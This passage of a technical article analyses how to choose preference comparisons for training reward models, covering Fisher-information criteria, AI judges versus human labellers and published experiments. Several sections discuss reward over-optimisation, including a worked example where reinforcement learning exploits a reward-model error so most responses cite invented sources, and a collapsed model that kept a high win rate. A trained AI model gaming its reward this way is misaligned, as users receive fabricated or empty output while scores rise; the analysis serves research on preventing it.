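Every round also has fixed costs, such as retraining the model and briefing the annotators. Suppose a developer has $10,000 and each round costs $500 before anyone labels anything. Ten rounds would leave $5,000 for labels, compared with $9,000 for two rounds. The ten-round design would need an FIR 44% lower than the two-round design's to make up for having fewer labels. This favours the two-round approach of Chaudhuri and colleagues.

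Delay can also make the target out of date. Skywork's labelling took about nine months, and if a developer keeps training the language model during such a project, its later responses will differ from those in the first batches. Labels on old responses still help if old and new responses depend on the same reward parameters, but I_p should be based on the new ones.

### Mixing human labels with labels from AI judges

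An AI judge costs very little. Banerjee and colleagues put the cost of a synthetic preference pair at one to two cents, including generating the conversation. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), marking passages in 1,000 texts cost about $500 with crowdworkers and $3.60 with an AI model. At such prices, there is little reason to be selective about which queries the AI judge labels. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* reports that AI labels for a whole pool of about 26,000 comments cost $28, less than the $44 for 530 human labels chosen by active learning.

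The developer can't simply add the information from the judge's labels to M, because those labels don't follow the same parameter as people's. If they did, hardly any human labels would be worth buying. Suppose that 60% of people prefer A in some type of comparison and the judge chooses A 75% of the time. A model fitted to unlimited AI labels would still have an excess log-loss of 0.054. About nine human labels, costing $12, would give the same average excess.

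More generally, suppose that the judge's log-odds differ from people's by an unknown amount with variance τ². If the AI labels carry M_A units of information about the judge's log-odds, they provide only

1/(1/M_A + τ²)

units about people's. This can never exceed 1/τ². With a typical difference of 0.3, the limit is 11 units, as much as 44 human labels on an evenly split comparison. A developer should therefore buy AI labels first and spend the rest of the budget on people, mainly for the types of comparison where the judge is least trustworthy. The theory in *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) addresses a related problem, learning from human preferences and AI-generated pseudo-labels under a fixed budget.

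Asking the judge repeatedly does not raise this limit. Banerjee and colleagues collected 32 votes per pair from their labelling judge, and on average 92% of the votes on helpfulness matched the majority. The votes therefore measure the judge's own preference precisely, but counting them as 32 independent human labels would greatly overstate the information in M.

Agreement rates can also overstate how closely a judge matches people. In *GDPval*, the automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, and experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. But if all the comparisons were equally close, a grader that always chose the experts' majority answer would agree with a single expert 82% of the time. Under the same assumption, the actual grader would have chosen the majority answer on only about three quarters of comparisons.

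The same trade-off between price and bias may partly explain the results of Banerjee and colleagues, who trained three language models on human or synthetic preferences. The gains from synthetic data came mostly within the first few hundred dollars and then levelled off. At every budget up to $1,000, synthetic data matched or beat human data. At $13,000, human data beat the best synthetic result on helpfulness for two of the three models, but for none of them on summarisation.

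These results do not isolate the effect of the labels, because the human and synthetic datasets also differed in their prompts and responses. An AI model also judged the winners, and it may have some of the same preferences as the labelling judge. Its agreement with two human annotators ranged from 66% to 78% on 50 comparisons per task.

Banerjee and colleagues split a $13,000 budget between human and synthetic data, with 95% to 99% going to human data, and the mixture almost always did worse than the better source alone. For one model on summarisation, the mixtures won 52% to 56% of comparisons, against 59% with human data alone and 72% with synthetic data alone. AI labels cost so little that spending 90% of the budget on human labels still yields 14 synthetic pairs for every human one. If the training gives each pair equal weight, the AI judge's preferences dominate the fit. A developer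 who wants the human labels to correct the judge has to model how the judge's preferences differ from people's, which requires both to label some of the same comparisons.

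## Whether log-likelihood is the right target for a reward model

If the model is correct and there are enough labels, the queries that minimise the FIR also minimise the expected excess log-loss. But developers rarely want a low log-loss for its own sake. They may need a reward model to predict what share of people prefer each response, rank the two responses in each pair correctly, pick the best of several responses, or serve as the objective for training a language model with reinforcement learning. Log-loss measures only the first of these directly, and the queries that reduce it most can be poor for the others.

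### How the best queries change with the aim

Suppose the margin is 1 on everyday pairs, so 73% of annotators agree, and 0.2 on code pairs, so 55% agree. As before, each type has its own parameter and code makes up a tenth of the target. The table compares two ways of allocating 400 labels.

| | 25% code queries | 80% code queries |
|---|---|---|
| FIR | 1.6 | 4.6 |
| Expected excess log-loss | 0.0020 | 0.0058 |
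| Chance of ordering everyday pairs wrongly | near zero | near zero |
| Chance of ordering code pairs wrongly | 16% | 4% |

The first design minimises the FIR and has about a third of the second design's excess log-loss. The second is better for ordering every pair correctly. Its 80 everyday labels are enough to show which everyday response people prefer, so the other 320 can go to the code pairs, where the preferred response is in doubt.

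Picking the best response is yet another aim. Suppose that response A beats B by a margin of 1, and B beats C by 0.1. About a dozen labels give a 95% chance of ordering A and B correctly, but ordering B and C with the same reliability takes about 1,100. Those 1,100 labels don't help a developer who uses best-of-N, because best-of-N only has to identify A.

For reinforcement learning, the size of the margins matters as well as their sign. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, start from a known formula for the language model that training aims at, usually called the policy. If the training objective is the average reward minus λ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

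(starting probability) × exp(reward/λ)

If two responses are equally likely at the start, with a margin of 1 and λ = 1, the best policy chooses the better one 73% of the time. A reward model that triples every margin, as one trained only on unanimous labels would, raises this to 95%. That reward model orders every pair correctly and picks the same response in best-of-N as the true reward, but its log-loss is poor and it makes the policy favor the better response too strongly.

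### Labels on pairs whose order is already settled

Zhao and Jun design queries for the second aim, ordering every pair correctly. They object that D-optimal and G-optimal designs depend on how uncertain each margin is but not on how far it is from zero. If the developer knows that one margin lies between 2 and 4 and another between −0.3 and 0.7, a design that reduces the widest interval will query the first pair, even though its order is already known and only the second pair's is in doubt.

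Their objective divides the uncertainty by the margin:

minimise over q: the largest value of √(zᵀ I_q⁻¹ z) / |θ0ᵀz| over all pairs z in the pool

As before, the numerator is proportional to the standard error of the estimated margin. The fitted model orders a pair correctly whenever the error in its estimated margin is smaller than the true margin, so the pair with the largest ratio is the hardest to order correctly. The number of labels needed grows with the square of that ratio. In the example above, this objective would put 95% of the queries on code pairs, which gives an FIR of about 19.

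Since the true margins are unknown, the algorithm works in rounds. It first fits a rough model to a warm-up sample. In each round, it computes the design at the current estimate and drops pairs from the unsettled list if their estimated margins exceed a threshold, which halves each round. When no pairs remain, the developer has to buy labels for all the main rounds' queries a second time and fit the final model to the new labels only, because the confidence bound requires queries chosen without regard to the answers. The warm-up is also impractical, since its formula requires more than five million labels for a model with 20 features at 95% confidence.

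Zhao and Jun also prove a lower bound on the number of labels needed by any method that reliably orders every pair. The leading term in their own method's label count matches this bound up to a constant and logarithmic factors. The constant depends on the largest margin, and the part they compute is about 1.2 if margins stay below 2 and about 19 if they can reach 5.

#### The greedy rule

For practical use they propose a simpler rule, which queries the pair with the largest value of

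confidence width − |estimated margin|

Here the width is the distance from the estimate to either end of the confidence interval. The score is the width minus the margin, which is how much that distance would have to shrink for the interval to exclude zero. In the example of the two intervals, the first pair has a width of 1 and an estimated margin of 3, so it scores −2. The second has a width of 0.5 and a margin of 0.2, so it scores 0.3 and the developer queries it. Uncertainty sampling uses only the margin, and G-optimal methods use only the width.

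Theorem 5 in their paper shows how many labels this can save. There are d types of pair, each with its own parameter. The last has a small margin ε, and the rest have a margin of 1. Settling a pair with margin m takes a number of labels proportional to 1/m². A rule that queries the widest interval spreads its labels almost evenly, so every type gets the 1/ε² labels that only the last one needs, for a total of d/ε². The greedy rule stops querying each easy type once it is settled, so it needs only d + 1/ε². With 100 types and ε = 0.1, the totals are 10,000 and 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

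If the types are equally common, the design that minimises the FIR also splits the labels evenly, so it needs the larger number too. But the greedy rule's allocation nearly doubles the FIR, because it uses about half of its labels on one type in a hundred. Without those labels, the developer might believe that 47.5% of people prefer a certain response, when 52.5% do. This mistake adds 0.005 nats to the log-loss on that type. If the aim is to order every pair correctly, it matters as much as reversing a preference that 99% of people share.

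The proof has a small gap. It uses the confidence width for queries fixed in advance, but the greedy rule chooses each query based on earlier answers. If the parameters are separate, slightly wider intervals that hold at every sample size should fix this.

The theorems assume that labels follow the model and that no pair is an exact tie, but near-ties are also a problem. The required number of labels grows with the inverse square of the margin, which is 10,000 at a margin of 0.01, and a pool of millions of pairs will contain many margins that small. The greedy rule could use the whole labeling budget on these pairs. If annotators are careless when two responses are close, these labels are also the least reliable in the pool.

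Zhao and Jun test their designs on accuracy and best-of-N selection. They leave open how a better reward model affects the language model that developers train with it.

### Choosing queries for the trained policy

Han and colleagues take up that question for direct preference optimization. They measure a design by how far the trained policy falls short of the best one on the KL-penalized objective, and prove upper and lower bounds on this shortfall. Both bounds depend on the choice of queries through a single information matrix, which leads to a trace criterion like the FIR.

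A rough version of the link follows from the formula for the best policy. The shortfall equals λ times the KL divergence between the trained policy and the best one. For small errors this is about 1/(2λ) times the variance of the reward model's error over responses from the best policy. Since a variance is half the average squared difference between two independent draws, a linear reward model fitted to n labels has

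expected shortfall ≈ E[zᵀ I_q⁻¹ z] / (4λn)

where the average is over pairs of responses that the best policy would generate. This differs from the FIR in two ways. The target consists of the trained policy's own responses, and the factor σ(1 − σ) is missing.

The factor returns if each prompt has only two possible responses, equally likely at the start. With λ = 1, the best policy then chooses each response as often as annotators do, and the shortfall equals the excess log-loss to leading order, so minimising the FIR is exactly right for training the policy. A weaker penalty (smaller λ) shifts the aim away from minimising log-loss and towards ordering close pairs correctly. For the same error in the margin, a tie counts 2.4 times as much as a pair with a margin of 2 when λ = 1, but about 750 times as much when λ = 0.25.

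Han and colleagues draw all their candidate responses from the starting model before labeling begins. Their method can choose the best pairs among those responses, but it cannot query a kind of response that appears only after training.

### When training changes the target

Reinforcement learning moves the target distribution p away from the pool, because the policy produces more of whatever the reward model scores highly.

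Suppose 90% of the pairs in the pool differ mainly in how detailed the responses are, and 10% in how much they flatter the user. Each difference has its own parameter. Training soon makes all the responses detailed, and the frequencies reverse, so 90% of later pairs differ mainly in flattery.

| Design | Share of flattery queries | FIR for the new target | Labels needed to match 1,000 random ones |
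|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling from the old pool | 10% | 9.11 | 1,000 |
| Lowest FIR for the old pool | 25% | 3.73 | 410 |
| Equal split (D-optimal) | 50% | 2.00 | 220 |
| Lowest FIR for the new target | 75% | 1.60 | 176 |

The design made for the old pool needs more than twice as many labels as the right one, but it is still much better than random sampling. With separate parameters, the square-root rule always makes this design flatter than the pool. It would do worse than random sampling only if detail pairs made up more than 96% of the target, and even then it would need at most 20% more labels.

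The old design can do harm when types share a parameter, because it may leave some types out entirely. In the earlier example, the design with the lowest FIR left out the pairs that differed by only one unit of detail. If training makes responses more alike, the target could consist entirely of such pairs. The lasting error would then be 0.054, compared with 0.024 for a model fitted to random queries.

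Rare responses can cause a larger failure. Suppose one response in 1,000 cites an invented source and all other responses are about equally good. The true reward of the flawed response is 2 below the rest, but the reward model puts it 2 above. Only 0.2% of random pairs contain exactly one such response, so the error lowers accuracy by 0.2 percentage points and adds 0.003 to the log-loss. Best-of-16 selects a flawed response whenever one appears, which happens on 1.6% of prompts. Reinforcement learning with λ = 0.25 multiplies the odds of a flawed response by e⁸, or about 3,000, so 75% of the trained policy's responses cite invented sources. With λ = 1, the figure would be 0.7%.

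### How far a reward model can be trusted

This kind of failure is called over-optimisation. The reward model's score keeps rising while true quality levels off or falls. Direct preference optimization has the same problem, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). Retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less than the last.

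More labels should allow more optimisation, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out how much. In their model, response rewards are independent normal variables with standard deviation s, and a fraction a of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. With n comparisons, a policy whose KL divergence from the starting model is at most K can gain no more than

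s · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2an)})

The limit on K arises because moving probability towards better responses increases the divergence. The limit on n arises because comparisons give no information about responses they do not include, so the policy can do no better than choose the best of the relevant responses among the 2n that annotators saw. Optimising beyond a divergence of about log(an) brings no benefit and risks exploiting errors.

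Because of the logarithm, extra labels raise the ceiling on the gain only slightly. If one response in 1,000 is relevant to a prompt, going from 100,000 comparisons to 125,000 raises the ceiling by 2%. A design that needs 20% fewer labels than random sampling increases the effective sample size by the same amount. However, real reward models generalise to responses nobody compared, so assuming independent rewards may understate the value of a good design.

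In Aouad and colleagues' experiments, however, the gains followed the predicted shape. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human labellers to label up to 300,000 comparisons, then trained smaller reward models on those labels. For the smallest model, the square root of log n fitted the highest gain from best-of-N with an R² of 0.992. Log n fitted almost as well (0.990), but the square root of n fitted less well (0.803). The experiments did not use human labels or reinforcement learning.

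### Whether accuracy predicts the trained model's quality

Researchers usually evaluate reward models by accuracy, the share of test pairs or sets on which the model scores the preferred response highest. How well accuracy predicts the final result depends on how the developer uses the reward model.

A reward model's benchmark score predicts its best-of-N performance well. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) scored 113 reward models on *RewardBench 2* and used each one to choose among 16 responses to questions from seven other tests. The correlation between the models' average scores on the benchmark and on the other tests was 0.87.

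The link was much weaker with reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained a policy with each of 17 reward models. Low benchmark scores somewhat predicted poor results, but reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different base models or were trained on different prompts. Some of the benchmark's top scorers therefore barely improved the policy. The contrast with best-of-N fits the account of a shifting target, since best-of-N doesn't change the language model.

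Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four language models with 13 reward models each and measured the gain in "true" reward, as scored by another reward model. Accuracy measures that ignore mistakes unlikely to affect training usually predicted this gain better than ordinary accuracy did. But no measure had a rank correlation above 0.4 with the gain, and some correlations were negative.

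In *R-Align* (2026), two AI judges had similar accuracy on three benchmarks. A policy was trained with each, and the reward rose steadily in both cases, but one policy kept improving while the other collapsed.

A more accurate judge can train a worse policy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared AI judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that give only the verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of story pairs at every model size, but the verdict-only judges trained the better story-writing policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. In another test, a reasoning judge saved partway through its training, with 79.2% accuracy, trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%.

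But the third AI model, which decided which policy was better, came from the same family as the judges and, like them, gave verdicts without reasoning. When Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare 80 pairs of stories, it preferred those from the less accurate judges only 42 times. Preferences that the third model shared with the judges may explain part of the original result.

#### Why a perfect reward model can be a poor teacher

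These studies all measured accuracy, not log-loss, so they do not show whether log-loss would be a better or worse predictor. Two theoretical results apply to both measures because they concern the true reward, which has zero excess log-loss.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that reinforcement learning is slow when the reward varies little among the responses the policy is likely to produce. Their lower bound on training time is proportional to the reward variance raised to the power −1/3, so a variance 1,000 times smaller raises the bound tenfold. If the policy mostly writes responses that people like about equally, a reward model that correctly gives them similar scores provides little to learn from. In their experiments, training on a less accurate reward model could raise the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself.

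Shang and colleagues identify a second way that an error in the reward model can help. Suppose that the best response has a reward of 1 but is rare, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and is common, and all others have a reward of −1. Training on the true reward initially makes the mediocre response dominant. The policy then rarely produces the best response, so progress can stall for a very long time. A reward model that wrongly scores the mediocre response at −1 avoids this delay. Both results concern the speed of training, which matters because developers stop training after a limited time. Parts of both results are proved only for simplified policies.

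A data-collection method can also suit one use and fail at another. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (*ActiveUltraFeedback*, 2026) tested a method that pairs a large model's response with a small model's and assumes that the large model's is better. They found that it gave good data for direct preference optimization but not for training reward models. Their own methods choose pairs with a large predicted difference in quality, whereas Zhao and Jun favour close pairs.

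### The case for log-likelihood

Despite these problems, log-likelihood has an advantage over the other aims because a low log-loss also limits other kinds of error. If 75% of people prefer one response, a model that misorders the pair must give that response a probability below 50%, which gives an excess log-loss of at least 0.131 nats on that pair. If the average excess log-loss is 0.002 nats, such misordered pairs can make up at most 1.5% of the target. The limit is 10% for pairs that split 60 to 40, and 40% for pairs that split 55 to 45. A low log-loss therefore tightly limits ordering errors where people clearly agree, and allows more of them on near-ties, where a mistake loses the least reward. But a model can order every pair correctly and still have a poor log-loss, as the model that tripled every margin did.

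Calibrated probabilities also make one reward model useful for many purposes. Developers use reward models to filter data, select responses and train policies, often with several values of λ. A model with accurate margins works for all of these, but queries chosen to settle the order of one pool's pairs may leave uncertain how large the margins are in pairs whose order is already clear. Developers who use direct preference optimization already maximise a likelihood.

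There is little direct evidence yet that accurate margins help in practice. The Ties section of *RewardBench 2* asks questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well if it separates right answers from wrong ones by more than it separates right answers from each other. Ties scores predicted best-of-16 results less well than scores on most other sections, although Malik and colleagues note that none of the seven tests behind those results measured this skill.

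The log-loss also depends on which pairs the developer averages it over. In the example of invented sources, the reward model's excess log-loss is 0.003 on pairs from the starting policy. It is 0.57 on pairs from the policy trained with λ = 0.25, because more than a third of those pairs contain exactly one flawed response. In those pairs, the model predicts that 88% of people will prefer the flawed response, but only 12% do. A few dozen labels on the new policy's responses would therefore expose the error.

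## What experiments on preference data found

The studies below test criteria related to the FIR, mostly with labels from AI models or with human labels collected earlier for another purpose. None of them tests the FIR directly, which would involve choosing comparisons to minimise it, paying people to label them, and comparing the fitted model's log-loss with that of a model trained on randomly chosen pairs. Such an experiment may exist for preference data.

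### The closest test

*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes the closest baseline to the FIR, called Target-info. It minimises a trace like the FIR, but with a matrix G in place of I_p. G measures how much an error in each direction would harm a language model trained on the fitted reward. G equals I_p if each prompt has two equally likely responses and λ = 1, as in a case discussed earlier.

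The experiment used 49,635 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of chatbot responses, along with stored verdicts from 17 AI judges. The algorithm chose 256 to 1,024 comparisons for a judge to label. The 32 to 512 human votes came from a separate sample, so the experiment tested the algorithm only on choosing AI labels. The reward model had only two features, both derived from a language model's embeddings. The table shows averages over all judges, 15 combinations of budgets and 15 random splits of the data.

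| Selection rule | Policy's shortfall (thousandths) | Log-loss on new human votes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 8.86 | 0.6752 | 57.8% |
| Random | 4.88 | 0.6727 | 58.2% |
| Uncertainty sampling | 13.42 | 0.6784 | 57.1% |
| D-optimal | 2.45 | 0.6703 | 58.2% |
| Target-info | 2.81 | 0.6705 | 58.2% |
| Target-info, adjusted for judge bias | 1.99 | 0.6699 | 58.3% |

The shortfall compares the policy implied by each reward model with the policy implied by a reference model fitted to other human votes. Relative to random selection, target-info cut the shortfall by 42% and nearly doubled the improvement in log-loss over the starting model. However, the log-loss gain over random selection was only 0.0022 nats, and accuracy did not change.

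Uncertainty sampling left the model worse than it started. This may be partly because the shortfall depends on the overall size of the reward weights, and near-ties provide little information about that size.

D-optimal design beat Target-info, even though it is a cruder criterion and Target-info is meant to minimise the shortfall. The likely cause is that Target-info's information matrix comes from a model that assumes the judge shares people's preferences. Du and colleagues propose a version that uses the same kind of trace but counts only the information about human preferences that remains after estimating the judge's bias. Its shortfall was 29% below Target-info's, and it beat Target-info in 14 of the 15 splits.

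The adjustment must learn the bias from earlier data. In a simulation with 960 judge labels, Target-info did better when such data were scarce, and the two methods performed equally well with about 960 earlier examples. Another simulation supports the large-sample theory. With one reward parameter and labels that followed the model, the average shortfall closely matched the formula at every sample size tested, from 240 to 15,360.

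### Reward models with frozen language models

Shen and colleagues compared eight selection rules on prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets. They used open-source reward models in place of human annotators. In each round, a rule chose 125 to 1,000 pairs from 20,000 candidates, and the researchers retrained a small network on embeddings from a frozen language model. They repeated this with three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters and five random seeds. They scored each rule by how well the trained network ranked 500 responses to each test prompt and how good its top-ranked response was.

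With the same number of labels, the two rules that maximise the weighted determinant gave better and more consistent results than the others. The others included uncertainty sampling, choosing the largest predicted margins, and maximising the determinant without the weight σ(1 − σ). The last is the most relevant to the FIR because it differs from the basic weighted rule only in the weight. Its worse results are evidence that giving predictable labels less weight helps in practice as well as in theory.

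Smaller batches further improved the two best-performing rules. Allowing comparisons between responses to different prompts helped every rule, especially uncertainty sampling. One possible reason is that two responses to the same prompt with similar rewards are often near-duplicates, while responses to different prompts usually have very different features even when their rewards are similar. A reward model can compare a poem with tax advice by scoring both, but a person might find the comparison meaningless.

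Zhao and Jun used real human labels from the same Anthropic data. They froze a small Gemma 2 model, fitted a linear reward head to its embeddings and requested labels in simulated batches of 50. They averaged accuracy on held-out pairs over 50 runs with different train-test splits. Their greedy rule, which queries the pair whose order is most in doubt, was consistently more accurate than five alternatives. D-optimal design did well at first and then improved little, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and eventually came close to the greedy rule.

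They say the D-optimal curve flattens because the method is non-adaptive, meaning it ignores the labels it collects. But their formula for the method includes the current parameter estimate, which changes with every batch. If their code follows the formula, the explanation is wrong. If the code leaves out the weight, the baseline is the unweighted determinant, which also lost in Shen and colleagues' comparison. Either way, the flattening is weak evidence against a properly weighted design.

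The way the data were coded handicapped another baseline, selective sampling. Zhao and Jun built each feature difference by subtracting the rejected response from the chosen one, so its sign contained the label. Selective sampling looks for pairs whose estimated margin may be low or negative. With this coding, it can select pairs whose stored label differs from the model's prediction, and some of those labels will be mistakes. The greedy rule uses only the size of the margin, so the coding does not affect it.

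The same study also tested best-of-8 selection on 1,000 new prompts, with two other reward models as judges. The greedy rule scored higher than all five baselines at all three labelling budgets, but some confidence intervals included zero, and the gains over D-optimal design were among the smaller. The percentages are easy to misread because they divide the improvement over a baseline by that baseline's gain over picking a response at random. If a random response scores 1.0, the baseline's choice 1.5 and the greedy rule's choice 1.55, the reported improvement is 10%.

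*Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) also found that choosing pairs carefully works better than choosing them at random when the labeling budget is small. Its best method uses a Swiss tournament, which matches competitors with similar records, and chooses the pairings by estimating how much information each would give.

### Training the language model itself

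The results are less consistent when the language model changes during the experiment. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested active selection in online DPO, in which the model being trained writes new responses at every step. The experiments covered four models with up to 7 billion parameters and three kinds of task, with three random seeds per setting. The AI judges ranged from a small reward model to GPT-5. The main measure was the win rate, the share of comparisons in which the judge preferred the trained model's response to the starting model's.

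They conclude that active selection has little or no advantage, but their tables are somewhat less favourable to it. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, model and judge, including all six that used a judge from the GPT-5 family. The largest gap among those six was 85% for random selection against 66% for active selection.

This does not count against the FIR, because the rule they tested uses nearly opposite criteria. It first picks the prompts with the highest entropy, which here measures how varied the model's responses are, not how evenly people would split. From those prompts, it picks the pairs with the largest predicted margins, which have the smallest Fisher weights. It does not consider how much the responses' features differ, the target distribution or what earlier labels have shown. When Shen and colleagues tested the largest-margin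 part of the rule separately, it performed worse than the weighted determinant.

Active selection did seem to prevent some failures. When Oh and colleagues chose pairs at random for the harmlessness task, Gemma-2B lost an average of 9.6 percentage points on general benchmarks with one judge and 12.4 with another. With active selection, it lost almost nothing. The spread of the results suggests that one run in each group of three lost about 28 points. In one such collapse, the model gave empty responses to all 16 sample prompts, but its win rate stayed above 70%.

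Three runs are too few to show that active selection prevents large losses. On the UltraFeedback dataset, random and active selection each lost more than nine points on average in three of nine settings.

#### Choosing prompts with clear winners

Guo and colleagues also favoured lopsided pairs but reported gains. They scored each prompt by its preference variance, which is how much a reward model's predicted preferences vary between pairs of responses to that prompt. Since each pair counts in both orders, the average prediction is always one half, so

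average of σ(1 − σ) = ¼ − preference variance

Choosing the prompts with the highest preference variance is therefore the same as choosing those whose pairs have the lowest average Fisher weight.

One experiment used DPO to train two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, on either a high-variance half of the prompts or a random half. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark with an AI judge, training on the high-variance half gave scores 0.2 to 3.4 percentage points higher, after a correction for response length. But the reward model used for labelling always marked the response with the higher score as preferred, so the labels lack the randomness that the Bradley–Terry model assumes. The benchmark also measures the trained policy, not log-loss. The result suggests that lopsided pairs can be good training data for DPO, even if they are poor queries for estimating a reward.

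The selected tenth of UltraFeedback beat the whole dataset by 34.3% to 32.5% on the same measure, but the comparison did not include a randomly chosen tenth. Training on the whole dataset brought no further improvement after about 64% of the data, so a random tenth might have come close too. The method also needs a good reward model before it can choose any prompts, and the labels to train that model cost money.

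#### The largest experiment

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports the largest reduction in the number of preference labels needed. The experiments trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 prompts, and a larger reward model, trained on human feedback, simulated people's choices. With fewer than 20,000 simulated choices, the new method matched a conventional method that used 200,000.

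For each prompt, the algorithm generates 16 responses. It uses 100 small networks to predict the preference in every pair, and queries the pair on which the predicted probabilities vary most. When the uncertainty is small, this variance is roughly

[σ(1 − σ)]² × variance of the estimated margin

The rule squares the weight, so it discounts predictable answers even more strongly than Fisher information does. It also avoids ties between near-duplicates, because the networks agree about them. For one prompt about the sentiment of a sentence, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

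The tenfold saving is measured against the conventional method, which differs from the new one in more than selection. The conventional method collected all its comparisons from the starting model, while the new one kept updating the model and comparing its latest responses. The new method also included a small change to the training signal that stopped performance from collapsing. A fair test of selection alone would use a baseline with the same updates that picks two of the 16 responses at random. Asghari and colleagues plot this baseline and say that uncertainty-guided selection brings enormous gains of its own.

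They also project a thousandfold saving at a million labels. They got that figure by extending the conventional method's curve to a billion labels, 5,000 times as many as they tested.

Their algorithm requests one label for each prompt and chooses only which responses to compare. It can't, for instance, move labels from everyday questions to code, which produced the savings in the earlier two-type example. Any gain from selection in this experiment is therefore on top of what a better mix of prompts might save. Their suggested next step is to choose the prompts as well.

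### When human labels replaced simulated ones

Two studies of control tasks, such as moving a robot or steering through a maze, suggest how much the source of the labels can matter. In one, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues simulated a cart balancing a pole and generated the preference labels from the simulator's reward function. Over ten runs, the version of their algorithm with D-optimal selection reached the highest reward and needed significantly fewer queries than the version without it. They list the lack of human feedback as a limitation.

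*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports experiments with both simulated preferences and stored labels from crowdworkers. With simulated preferences on 12 tasks, an active method that queries the pairs on which its models' predictions differ matched or beat the other algorithms in most cases, but did very badly on two tasks. With the crowdworkers' labels, no method did better with active selection than with random selection.

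They suggest that the crowdworkers may have had several different sets of preferences, which the models could not represent. This would violate assumption A3, that labels follow the model. The explanation may also be less specific. Every method predicted the human labels poorly, and if a model can't learn much from any of the available labels, changing which ones it gets will make little difference.

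### The computing cost of selection

Oh and colleagues found that a cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model on one H200 graphics processor took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random selection. Most of the extra time went into generating candidate responses and scoring them with the full language model.

That is a heavy overhead when an AI judge supplies the labels for a cent or two each, but it matters much less when people supply them. If the processor costs $4 an hour, the extra 172 seconds cost about 19 cents. Even if a cycle produced only one label, this would be well below the $1.30 that Banerjee and colleagues estimate for a human comparison. The extra time would not add much delay either, because 20 annotators who took two minutes per comparison would need about eight minutes for a batch of 64.

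Selection takes even less compute with a frozen language model. Shen and colleagues could retrain their small network on 10,000 labels in a few minutes, and their determinant rule is fast enough to choose pairs while a user waits.

### Where selection helped

| Study | Source of the training labels | What the rule favours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | AI judges and stored human votes | Information relevant to the policy | Lower log-loss than random, same accuracy |
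| Shen and colleagues | Reward models | Weighted determinant | Best of eight rules |
| Zhao and Jun | Stored human labels | Pairs whose order is in doubt | Most accurate of six rules |
| *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* | Stored human labels | Disagreement between models | No gain over random |
| Schlaginhaufen and colleagues | Simulator's reward | Unweighted determinant | Fewer queries |
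| Asghari and colleagues | Reward model | Uncertain predicted preferences | Large gain, partly from other changes |
| Guo and colleagues | Mostly a reward model | Prompts with clear winners | 0.2 to 3.4 points above random |
| Oh and colleagues | AI judges | Varied responses, large margins | Usually below random |

Selection helped most consistently with frozen features, where the developer fits a small model and the information formula describes reasonably well what that model learns. But those experiments also mostly used rules based on information or uncertainty, while two of the three that trained the whole language model used rules that favoured large margins. The table therefore can't show whether the features or the rule made the difference. Asghari and colleagues got good results by combining an uncertainty-based rule with full training, which suggests the rule mattered, but they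 changed the rest of the training too.

The budget's size also matters. If the pool is fixed, every rule gives the same training data once people have labelled all of it, so any advantage must eventually disappear. D-optimal design's early lead in Zhao and Jun's experiment fits this pattern. In the Chatbot Arena experiment, for any given number of human votes, adjusting for the judge's bias helped less as the number of judge labels grew.

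Active learning can improve more on random sampling when the pool is uneven. Zhao and Jun tested their slower, round-based algorithm on an artificial pool of 100 pairs, 40 of which had margins below 0.1 and differed along nearly the same direction. Random sampling takes most of its labels from the other 60 pairs, whose order is easy to learn. Real pools may be much more even. Oh and colleagues suggest that the current model's responses are already varied and relevant enough that random pairs are good enough.

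Before buying most of the labels, a developer can check whether better selection could save many of them. After fitting a model to a pilot sample, they can calculate the lowest FIR that any choice of queries would achieve and compare it with d, the FIR of random sampling from the target. If the two are close, better selection can't save many labels, at least under the fitted model.

### What stored labels cannot show

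Stored labels make it easy to repeat an experiment 50 times and ensure that every rule gets the same answer to the same question. They also remove most of the practical difficulties of choosing queries for people to answer.

Experiments that use stored labels don't account for the price of labeling. Stored labels are free to the experimenter, so a rule that picks long legal documents appears to cost no more than one that picks short chat replies. As the earlier example of everyday and code questions showed, such a rule can need fewer labels than random sampling and still cost more.

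Experiments on stored data also can't show how annotators would respond to the selection itself. In a stored dataset, people judged close pairs among many easy ones. An active learner might give them hundreds of close pairs in a row, and they could become tired or careless, or start relying on a shortcut such as length. The experimenter can't ask the same person again to find out, or send a difficult pair to someone more reliable. Each pair in Zhao and Jun's experiment had one fixed label, so no selection rule could collect several people's judgments of the same pair.

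Using stored data also limits the target distribution. Researchers usually split one dataset at random into training and test pairs, so the pool and the target have the same distribution, and random sampling already draws from the target. Such experiments don't test the case where choosing queries could matter most, when users ask different questions from those in the pool or training changes the responses.

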